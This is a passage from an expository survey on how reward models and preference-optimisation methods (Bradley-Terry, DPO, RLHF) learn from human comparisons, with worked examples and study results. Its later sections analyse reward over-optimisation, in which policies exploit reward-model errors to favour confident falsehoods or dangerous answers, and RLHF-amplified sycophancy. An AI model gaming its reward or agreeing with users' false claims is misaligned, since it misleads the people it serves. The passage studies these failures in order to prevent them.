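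These theorems describe what can go wrong, but they don't measure how wrong current models of people are. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, the less accurate model still led to near-optimal policies with enough comparisons.

### When the same person answers differently

All these methods assume that each person has settled values to find. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session with the layout changed. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second.

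People gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when one patient was clearly favoured, and 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs in the second study. These figures understate how often people changed their minds, because the measure cannot fall below 50%, and someone who answered at random 20 times would score about 59% on average. Two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would differ about a fifth of the time, given how much participants varied. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

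Even so, people disagreed with one another much more than with themselves. On the most evenly divided pair, answers split 53% to 47%, so two different people would give different answers about half the time. Saravanan and colleagues proposed this comparison to tell lasting disagreement from shared uncertainty, and here most of the disagreement was lasting.

The changes also affected models fitted to each person. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and measured how often two models made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they did the same with a simulated person who followed one fixed rule.

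| Models compared, second study | Random forest (a flexible model) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule | 88.6% | 89.3% |

Even the perfectly consistent rule produced models that disagreed on about 11% of pairs, because one session supplies few choices to learn from. Small samples could therefore account for more than half of the random forests' disagreement for real people. Models of different people agreed nearly as often as models of the same person trained on separate sessions, which surprised the researchers. This comparison understates how distinctive each person was, because the models for different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which gave them up to ten times as much data and made them more reliable.

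Boerstler and colleagues also take the gap between real people and a simulated person who follows a fixed rule as evidence that participants changed how they made decisions between sessions. The gap could equally come from people who kept the same values but were inconsistent on close calls, since the simulated person was never inconsistent.

Several findings fit this explanation. People changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial pairs). This result is partly circular, because the weights were fitted to choices that included the repeated ones. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and when a pop-up asked them to confirm their choice, they went back less than 2% of the time.

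Someone who thinks about the cases for two weeks and changes their mind would give one answer in the early sessions and another in the later ones. The stability measure ignores the order of the answers, so it gives this person the same score as someone who switches between the same answers at random. If answers change because people are learning, a developer should rely on the later ones, because averaging all the sessions would include views they have given up.

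Other participants may have had no settled view and formed a new opinion each time. Repeating the question would let the developer estimate precisely how often such a person picks each patient, but that frequency would not represent a settled view about who should receive the kidney. As with preference cycles, it would help to ask people which of their conflicting answers they stand by, especially if they can answer "neither".

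## What reward models built on language models learn from comparisons

Annotators' choices may not reveal what they liked about the answers they picked, even if they stand by every choice. Suppose an annotator wants careful answers, and every careful answer in the training data is also formal. A utility function that adds $w_c$ for care and $w_f$ for formality fits the choices equally well with weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, because only the sum of the weights affects any comparison. But if the annotator has to choose between a careful, informal answer and a careless, formal one, the three versions predict that they will pick the careful answer 88%, 50% and 12% of the time, respectively.

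When several features could each explain the choices people make, statisticians call the problem confounding. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve it. Using a neural network doesn't solve it either, because that only adds more features that could explain the choices.

Correlations in real data are rarely perfect, but strong ones cause similar trouble when data are limited. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used UltraFeedback, a common training dataset that rates each answer's truthfulness and how well it follows instructions. They generated choices from a utility function that weighted truthfulness at 1/4 and instruction-following at 3/4, and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on samples that differed in how strongly the two ratings were correlated.

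| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy fell by less than 2 points on similar pairs but by nearly 7 on the other pairs. A developer who tested only on similar pairs would miss the larger drop. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, close to the value in the third row.

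### Which features the models pick up

When several explanations fit the comparisons, a reward model often learns one that relies on an easily detected feature. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes two synthetic datasets in which the chosen answers came from a larger Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a smaller one. The chosen answer was longer in about 81% of comparisons, so a model could get that share right just by counting characters.

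Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how far such shortcuts depart from what people want. They rewrote answers to increase one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as they could. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. They disagreed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for lists, because people liked lists too.

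The training data contained a milder version of these preferences. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one had a list-like structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Jargon may have come with expertise in the original answers, and the rewriting removed that connection.

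The researchers then added training pairs in which the rewritten answer always lost. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left overall accuracy on RewardBench about the same. The added pairs break the correlation directly, but they rely on the assumption that more of each feature makes an answer worse, and people didn't think that of lists.

Which values a reward model rewards also depends on the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings. They used them to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based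 model to words about love and relationships. The original language models already differed in this way before any preference training.

With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap between Qwen-based models and the other two. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but the result is plausible because few comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers bear on whether freedom matters more than love. Training therefore leaves the network's initial leaning largely in place.

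### Choosing between a value and a surface feature

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, deliberately confounded moral values with surface features. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always picks options with the same moral value and the same surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer AI tools that avoid harm and adapt to their users over tools that correct past errors and never change their behaviour. The test question then swaps the surface features, so that the tool that avoids harm never adapts and the tool that corrects errors does. If the model predicts that the user will still choose the tool that avoids harm, it has generalised from the value rather than the surface feature.

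The values were six duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and keeping faith, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. The researchers used language models to generate candidate surface features and people's ratings to select 20 of them.

People took part in three checks. In the first, raters who took a side classified the values and the selected surface features correctly 90% of the time. In the second, participants learned which value a user preferred and predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials. In the third, participants learned which value and surface feature each option was meant to have, and matched the descriptions to the options with 98% accuracy.

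Nine language models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and each was below 50%. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often than the larger one. The rate also varied by value, reaching 51% for tradition.

Both explanations fit the examples perfectly, so a model that follows the surface feature has not misread the evidence. The 30% rate shows which explanation the models favoured, but it can't be compared with a human rate because none of the three checks gave people the models' task. The ambiguity of the examples explains the result of a follow-up experiment less well. When the researchers explicitly told the models to go by the underlying value, the rate rose only to 33%. The models could identify the values accurately when someone named them,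 so they seem to have difficulty working out from the examples which value was at stake.

The benchmark tests what models infer from examples in a prompt. It does not train reward models, although its designers hope it reveals tendencies the models acquired in training. The nine models, which include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models, so the 30% may not describe current systems.

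### Adding structure to a flexible model

Researchers have tried to make reward models distinguish between qualities by giving them more structure. In each approach below, designers fix some parts and the model learns the others from data.

| Approach | Learned from data | Fixed by designers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate score for each named quality | Features of answers, and how each quality depends on them | The list of qualities, and which labels belong to which |
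| Directions from principal component analysis | The main ways in which chosen and rejected answers differ | That the directions are at right angles, and what to call them |
| Judging against written principles | How to interpret and apply the principles | The principles, or a procedure for deriving them |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness on the Anthropic dataset, which mixes judgments of both. The two groups of annotators also wrote different kinds of prompts, so the kind of prompt is nearly enough to identify the standard of judgment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a network with shared features and a separate final layer for each standard. They then used artificial labels to test it on mismatched cases, such as harmlessness judgments about ordinary requests.

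When prompt and standard matched in every training example, a network with separate layers was just under 55% accurate on mismatched cases, barely better than guessing, and a network without them did no better. Once the training data included some mismatched cases, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that separate layers helped significantly, and that penalising features that revealed which standard applied helped further.

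Principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the directions in which data vary most, does not require anyone to name the qualities of a good answer in advance. A reward model usually represents an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a long list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ and scores it with a weighted sum, $w^\top \phi(x,y)$. A preference is therefore a direction, given by the weights $w$, in the space of these numbers. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen answer's in each of 550,000 comparisons. They then extracted the direction along which these differences vary most, the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on, using each direction as a separate score.

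With a reward model based on Gemma 2B, one direction picked the preferred answer in 96.4% of comparisons about humour, while an ordinary single score did so in 69.0%. However, the researchers chose that direction as the best of 100 using the same test questions, which numbered only a little over 80. The best of 100 sets of random guesses would score about 64% on a test of that size, so luck doesn't explain the result, but the selection exaggerates it. Across all categories in that test combined, the best direction reached 73.5% and the single score 71.4%.

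The method doesn't resolve confounding either. If careful answers are always formal, it finds a single direction that combines care and formality. There is also no reason to expect people's values to be at right angles to each other.

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view by re-expressing a language model's internal activity as a few active features from a very large set. People can often label these features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a reward model so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten most prominent features in a model that judges truthfulness, and relates four of them directly to whether a statement is correct. One is labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks". Such labels could help a developer notice that a score meant to measure care depends on formality, though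 someone would still have to decide what to do about it.

Written principles seem better suited to the problem because they can state which quality matters, as in "prefer careful answers, whatever their tone". A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it judges, and designers can give it principles or a rubric to follow. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives principles from existing comparisons, so that people can inspect the principles for bias and AI annotators can apply them.

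Measurements so far are less encouraging than the idea. In the Deep Value Benchmark, models followed the value 30% of the time, and this fell to 25% when they were asked to reason step by step. Ashkinaze and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning often mentioned the surface features. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, language models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Neither study trained its models to judge by a rubric, so models trained that way may do better.

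### When the winner's score falls

A learning method is monotone if training on a comparison can't lower the score of the answer that won. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models with DPO and found that a training step sometimes lowered the winning answer's score.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the same effect with a weighted sum of two features, so the size of the network isn't the root cause. Suppose the first feature counts jokes. Answer A has one joke, B has two, and C has none but has some of the second feature. All the weights start at zero. If an annotator prefers A to B, the model can use only B's extra joke to tell them apart, so training makes the weight for jokes negative. With a weight of −0.5, A scores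 −0.5, B scores −1 and C stays at 0. A now ranks below C, which nobody has judged, even though A won its only comparison.

The same thing can happen in a neural network. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ describe how the winner's and loser's scores respond to small changes in the network's parameters. After one small training step,

$$\text{change in the winner's score} \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{change in the gap} \propto \|g_w - g_l\|^2.$$

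The winner's score falls if the loser has the same features more strongly. In the joke example, $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,0)$, so the first expression is $1 - 2 = -1$. The second expression can never be negative, so the winner's score still rises relative to the loser's.

Bareilles and colleagues prove a similar result for fully trained models. Under mild conditions, adding a comparison with a small weight widens the gap between winner and loser. The result covers DPO but not IPO, which trains the model toward a fixed gap and can narrow a larger one. With DPO, both answers can therefore become less probable as long as the loser's probability falls further, and the lost probability goes to answers that may not have appeared in any comparison.

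A Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for every answer is monotone if training also pulls the scores towards zero, but it gives a score of zero to every answer missing from the training comparisons. Fageot and colleagues prove that some models can be monotone and still generalise. In the simplest case, each answer belongs to one group, and its score is a group score plus an individual adjustment. When answer A beats answer B, A's score rises. If they are in different groups, the score of A's group rises. If they are in the same group, the group score cancels out and only the individual adjustments change. On simulated data, this model needed fewer comparisons than the model with separate scores to reach the same accuracy.

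The restriction on how answers share features is hard to meet when there are many answers and few features. The conditions that Bareilles and colleagues give for such a guarantee involve every possible answer to a prompt, and they think language models are unlikely to meet them.

It isn't clear that reward models should guarantee that preferring an answer never lowers its score. Suppose annotators prefer answer A, which has one joke, to answer B, which has two. If they enjoy one joke but not two, lowering A's score is a mistake. But if A has one factual error and B has two, the model should learn that errors are bad and rank A below an answer without any. A monotone model can't lower A's score after that comparison. Fageot and colleagues worry that people who see a preferred answer lose points will stop trusting the system or report their preferences tactically. That is a good reason to want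 the guarantee, even though it sometimes blocks a correct inference.

### When a fixed form rules out the right things

A restriction is most useful when designers know that a feature should not affect the score and can remove it without removing anything else. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models. To find the direction for length, they compared the networks' internal numbers for short and long correct solutions to the same maths problems. If $p$ is that direction (with length 1) and $h$ is the list of numbers for a new answer, they replaced $h$ with

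$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

before computing the score. The data determine the direction, while the designers decide that it shouldn't count.

In the oldest of the five models, which favoured long answers, the correlation between length and score on a broader test fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, and these models instead sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

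The same method failed for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions on which each reward model normally scored the correct answer highest, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right. They conclude that agreement is entangled with useful information in these networks. A fixed rule for agreement would be wrong in any case, because the value of agreement depends on whether the user is right, and a model must be flexible enough to represent that interaction.

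A Bradley-Terry model can also include style as separate, fixed terms. *MedArena* (2026), which compares medical chatbots using clinicians' votes, adds weights for length, headers, lists and bold text to each chatbot's skill rating. This separates style from skill if chatbots of similar quality write in different styles. If the better chatbots also write longer answers because they include more of the important facts, the model may attribute some of the effect of those facts to length. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, notes that style is hard to separate from genuine preference.

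In the opening example, a designer could set the weight for formality to zero. If the annotator was indifferent to formality, the model would learn the right preference from data that no flexible model could interpret reliably. But if the annotator wanted formal answers, the model would fit the data equally well but learn a preference for carefulness instead. The comparisons can't show which is true, so the designer needs either some other reason for the restriction or a few pairs in which the careful answer is the informal one.

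## How the choice of preference model changes the trained system

A reward model that has learned the wrong preference can still predict nearly all of the annotators' choices. Training a policy on it is a harder test, because training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answers rather than a random sample, and some of those answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong.

### How a small error takes over

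Suppose half of a language model's answers to a question are plain and deserve a score of 0, 49% are good and deserve 1, and the remaining 1% are confident falsehoods that deserve −2. A reward model scores the plain and good answers correctly but gives the falsehoods a score of 2, perhaps because annotators mistook confidence for expertise. It ranks the worse answer higher in only about 2% of random pairs. The table shows the best policy under the penalised objective as $\beta$, the weight on staying close to the starting model, decreases.

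| $\beta$ | Share of falsehoods | Average score from the reward model | Average score deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 52% | 1.51 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 2.00 | −1.99 |

A little training helps because it makes good answers more common and plain ones rarer. With more training, falsehoods become dominant because their probability grows exponentially with their inflated score. The developer sees the third column, which improves with every row. Sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score has a similar effect. The answer kept is a falsehood 4% of the time with four samples and 99% of the time with 500.

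This pattern is called reward over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) is the standard demonstration. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

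DPO is also prone to over-optimization, even though it has no separate reward model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, note that the training loss can keep improving while the model's answers get worse, sometimes worse than before training. Stopping early doesn't reliably help, because the loss on held-out comparisons only loosely tracks the quality of the answers the model writes. They attribute the problem to DPO and RLHF both treating an estimated reward as if it were exact. If two answers have nearly the same estimated score but one estimate is much less certain, both methods still favour the answer with the slightly higher score.

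PEPO splits the comparisons into parts and trains a copy of the policy on each. The final probability of an answer is proportional to the lowest probability that any copy gives it, after an adjustment for each prompt. Suppose three copies give a falsehood with probability 60%, 2% and 3%, and a sound answer the rest of the time. Ignoring the adjustment, the lowest values are 2% for the falsehood and 40% for the sound answer, so the combined policy gives the falsehood about 5% of the time. Averaging the copies instead would give about 22%.

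Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires data that cover every policy it might choose. The proof applies to a finite table of prompts and answers and assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. PEPO also improved on DPO in tests with language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. But comparing copies reveals only errors on which the copies differ, and every copy will learn the same error if annotators throughout the dataset mistake confidence for expertise.

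### When annotators don't choose as the model assumes

A wrong assumption about how people choose can distort a policy even with unlimited data. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson et al., 2023) calls this annotator misspecification. In its main example, one simulated annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. Each comparison comes from one of them, but the data don't record which. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

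In a simplified case, half the annotators like iced coffee best, half like hot coffee best, and both groups rank lukewarm second. Every pair then splits evenly, so Bradley-Terry gives all three temperatures the same score. If the comparisons instead came from a single person who liked both iced and hot coffee, lukewarm would lose nearly every comparison and the model would learn to avoid it.

The researchers repeated the experiment with sentences. They trained one language model on short sentences (up to 20 tokens, or pieces of text) and another on long ones (30 to 50 tokens), and used both as annotators for 32,768 pairs. A policy trained on the mixed choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. When the choices came from one simulated annotator who liked short and long sentences equally, the policy learned to write both. The researchers separated the two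 annotators in the coffee problem without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed with sentences.

They also showed that an annotator's choices depend heavily on the rule that connects them to the annotator's tastes. Under Luce's choice axiom, an annotator represented by a language model picks sentences in proportion to their probability. Each added token lowers a sentence's probability, so even the annotator trained on long sentences picked short ones over long ones 97% of the time. When the researchers corrected for length, it did so only 5% of the time. The annotator's tastes were the same in both cases, so a developer who assumed the wrong rule would misread them badly.

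Dumoulin and colleagues prove that, for a family of annotator rules, a model recovers the annotator's tastes exactly if it uses the same rule as the annotator. They simulated all their annotators, so the results show what can happen when the model's rule differs from the annotator's, but not which rule people follow.

### What a limited policy does to DPO

The derivation of DPO assumes that training can set the probability of every answer independently. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer changes the probability of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO favour the wrong answer even if annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

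DPO gives each answer a score equal to $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability before training. A reward function can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each answer, and the scores that a limited policy can produce form a thin surface in that space. The true reward function usually lies off this surface. DPO then finds the point on the surface whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of answers by how often annotators compared it. Changing the mix of comparisons can therefore change the result, even if preferences stay the same.

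Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The starting model gives each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the answers in the proportions

$$e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1.$$

It can make A more common only by making B less common. The DPO scores are $(\beta\theta, -\beta\theta, 0)$, which can never match the true rewards. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited data, the results are:

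| Training | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

When annotators mostly compare A with C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C. But it can make A more likely only by making B, the best answer, less likely, so the policy ends up worse than before training. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens whenever more than about 65% of comparisons are between A and C. RLHF cannot lower the average reward this way if its reward model is accurate. This assumption favors RLHF, though, because real reward models also have limits. Ge and colleagues showed that fitting a reward model as a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a preference that all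 annotators share.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable extra score for each answer. In the example, the true rewards split into two parts:

$$(1, 2, 0) = -0.5 \times (1, -1, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).$$

The policy can act on the first part by lowering $\theta$. The second part gives A and B the same bonus, which should not affect the policy, because near the starting point it can only make one more likely by making the other less likely. DPO has to fit both parts using $\theta$ alone. AuxDPO can fit the bonus with the extra scores, so the policy moves towards B for any mix of comparisons that includes every pair.

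Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on academic subjects, before training on UltraFeedback. Its accuracy was 27.1% after training with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The geometry may not explain these gains. The theory covers every possible answer to every prompt, but a model with billions of parameters can probably fit any scores for the much smaller number of answers in its training data. The extra scores might help for other reasons, such as absorbing noisy labels.

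A second, less convincing criticism of DPO comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that a policy can reduce its DPO loss and still be more likely to give the answer that people reject. Suppose the starting model favours a bad answer by 99 to 1, while 73% of annotators prefer the good one. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy still favours the bad answer by about 36 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it favours the good one by about 220 to 1.

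With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, the two methods agree even when the starting model is this bad. RLHF's best policy makes the bad answer more likely than the good one at $\beta = 1$, as the researchers acknowledge, and so does the policy at which DPO's predictions match the annotators' choices. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the two methods have different goals in this case. Their example does show that the penalty can preserve a starting model's bad behavior even when a clear majority of annotators disagree with it.

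### When preference training increases agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user says even when it is false. It often gets worse after preference training, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this should happen. Take a prompt in which the user says something false. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, and let $M_1$ and $M_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that agree and the answers that correct the user. Training under the penalised objective changes the share that agree by

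$$\frac{p(1-p)(M_1 - M_0)}{p M_1 + (1-p) M_0}.$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $M_1$ is greater than $M_0$. If 30% of the answers agree before training, and agreeing answers score 1 while corrections score 0, training with $\beta = 1$ raises the share that agree to 54%. If only 1% agree before training, the share rises to 2.7%, so a model that already rarely agrees with false claims changes little at this setting.

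The result depends on the spread of scores within each group as well as the average, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 5, so the average correction scores only 0.5. If half the answers agree at the start, light training with $\beta = 10$ raises agreement slightly, to 51%. With $\beta = 1$, the few corrections that score 5 gain so much weight that agreement falls to 15%.

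If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the average scores of agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log odds that annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correction. The reward model can therefore score corrections higher on average even when annotators choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons, if they reject a few of the agreeing answers very strongly.

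This connection can break when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. One counterexample has two agreeing answers, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. The starting model produces a, b, c and d 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, respectively. Annotators choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time and c over b 64% of the time, so their preferences form a cycle. The average log odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted Bradley-Terry scores favour correction by about 0.07.

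The fitted model may not have made a harmful mistake here. The average log odds are positive mainly because of the lopsided choice between b and d, and agreeing answers win only 48% of the comparisons with corrections. But if c and d are instead the answers that agree with the user, the average log odds favour correction, while the fitted scores favour agreement. Training on those scores with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the share of agreeing answers from 40% to 67%. The example depends on a strong cycle, and there is little evidence of such cycles in human choices.

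The researchers took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer. A language model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and their size made little difference.

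They then had another language model write several answers to each of the same prompts and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the size of the problem is less certain. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user and the corrections from one instructed to be accurate, so the reward models may have responded partly to differences in tone. Developers of deployed systems also often use much larger reward models.

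To prevent the increase, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the scores of agreeing answers to prompts that contain a false claim. If $M_1$ is greater than $M_0$, the penalty is

$$\lambda = \beta \ln\frac{M_1}{M_0},$$

which returns agreement to its starting level and changes the trained policy as little as possible. They did not test it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement and a list of prompts on which the user is wrong, which is much harder to draw up for contested moral questions than for trivia.

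### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their study of Bradley-Terry models, start from the argument described earlier that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. They call a model that does this order-consistent. On this view, developers may not need a much better account of human choice, despite all these failures.

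One alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is an ordinary classifier. The developer labels each chosen answer 1 and each rejected answer 0, ignores which answers were paired, and trains the classifier to predict the label. The log odds of a 1 serve as the reward. In effect, the classifier estimates how often an answer beats a typical rival, which ranks the answers to a prompt correctly if they all face similar rivals.

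Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without fine-tuning on example answers, and took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. "Golden" reward models replaced human annotators. The researchers trained small reward models on fixed numerical representations of the answers, used them to pick the best of 500 answers, and measured how much the golden score improved.

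Classification generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models. With 40,000 comparisons, the researchers varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, and the Bradley-Terry models' performance fell more as errors increased. These models did better than classification only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. When the researchers varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000, classification did better at every number tested.

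The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model: the probability that they chose the better answer was a logistic function of the gap between the golden scores. Classification did better even though that model was correct, so its advantage must come from how well each method learns from limited, noisy data. The result is therefore not evidence that people depart from the Bradley-Terry model.

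The test also suited an argument about order, because picking the best of $N$ answers depends only on how the scores rank them. Shapira and colleagues show that if there are no ties and a fraction $U$ of the starting model's answers score no higher than a given answer, picking the best of $N$ multiplies that answer's probability by $N U^{N-1}$. Penalised training also depends on the size of the scores.

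Suppose a starting model gives three answers to a medical question equally often. One is correct and kind, one is correct but curt, and one recommends a dangerous dose. Two reward models rank the answers in that order, but the first scores them 2, 1.9 and −2, while the second scores them 2, 1.9 and 1.8.

| Method | Correct and kind | Correct but curt | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four, either reward model | 80% | 19% | 1% |
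| Penalised training with $\beta = 1$, first reward model | 52% | 47% | 1% |
| Penalised training with $\beta = 1$, second reward model | 37% | 33% | 30% |

Both reward models are order-consistent, but training on the second produces a dangerous assistant. A smaller $\beta$ would help with the second model, though it would also move the assistant further from the starting model on every other prompt.

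A reward model also has to order answers correctly at the top of the ranking. Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model which agrees with nearly all noisy labels must also rank most pairs correctly. But the reward model in the opening example ranked 98% of random pairs correctly and still picked a false answer 99% of the time when choosing from 500 answers.

### Changing the labels or changing the model

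Sun and colleagues varied both the training objective and the data, making theirs the most direct comparison of the two. Their results suggest that the choice of answer pairs can matter more than the choice of objective. In one test, annotators compared the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, which were nearly equal in quality. Reward models trained on these comparisons often failed to improve the golden score. Performance improved substantially when annotators instead compared answers to different prompts. Comparing across prompts made much less difference when the answers were the best and worst of the ten.

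The reason is that annotators make more mistakes when the answers are close in quality. In a simple model from the same study, the share of correct labels depends only on the annotators' skill multiplied by the spread in quality among the answers. In one of the study's examples, doubling either one raises the share from 67% to 78%. A developer who can't find better annotators can get the same improvement by using answers that vary more in quality.

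A golden reward model can easily compare answers to different prompts because it gives every answer a number. It is much less clear how a person should judge whether a good poem is better than a good explanation of a tax rule. The gain from such comparisons might be smaller with real annotators, or they might choose based on which question they found more interesting.

Other studies also suggest that the data affect the outcome. In Dumoulin and colleagues' sentence experiment, changing only the annotators, with the same training rule and number of pairs, determined whether the policy succeeded. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy reflects what annotators prefer rather than a failure to model their preferences. The evidence on the form of the model is mixed. Scoring pairs gained about one point on a benchmark, learned link functions helped most in simulations designed to need them,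 and the large differences in lost utility between RLHF and Nash learning are worst cases.

Few of these experiments measured anything moral.

| Study | Source of the preferences | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Dumoulin and colleagues | Simulated annotators | Coffee temperature and sentence length |
| Gopalan and colleagues | Mostly AI ratings of answers | Accuracy on benchmarks |
| Shapira and colleagues | Public reward models trained on human comparisons | Agreement with users' mistaken suggestions |
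| Sun and colleagues | Golden reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness | Score from the golden model |

None of the four studies trained two policies on the same human moral judgments and changed only the preference model. Shapira and colleagues come closest, since correcting a user's mistake is part of honesty. Sun and colleagues' harmlessness data concern moral questions, but another reward model determined what counted as harmless.

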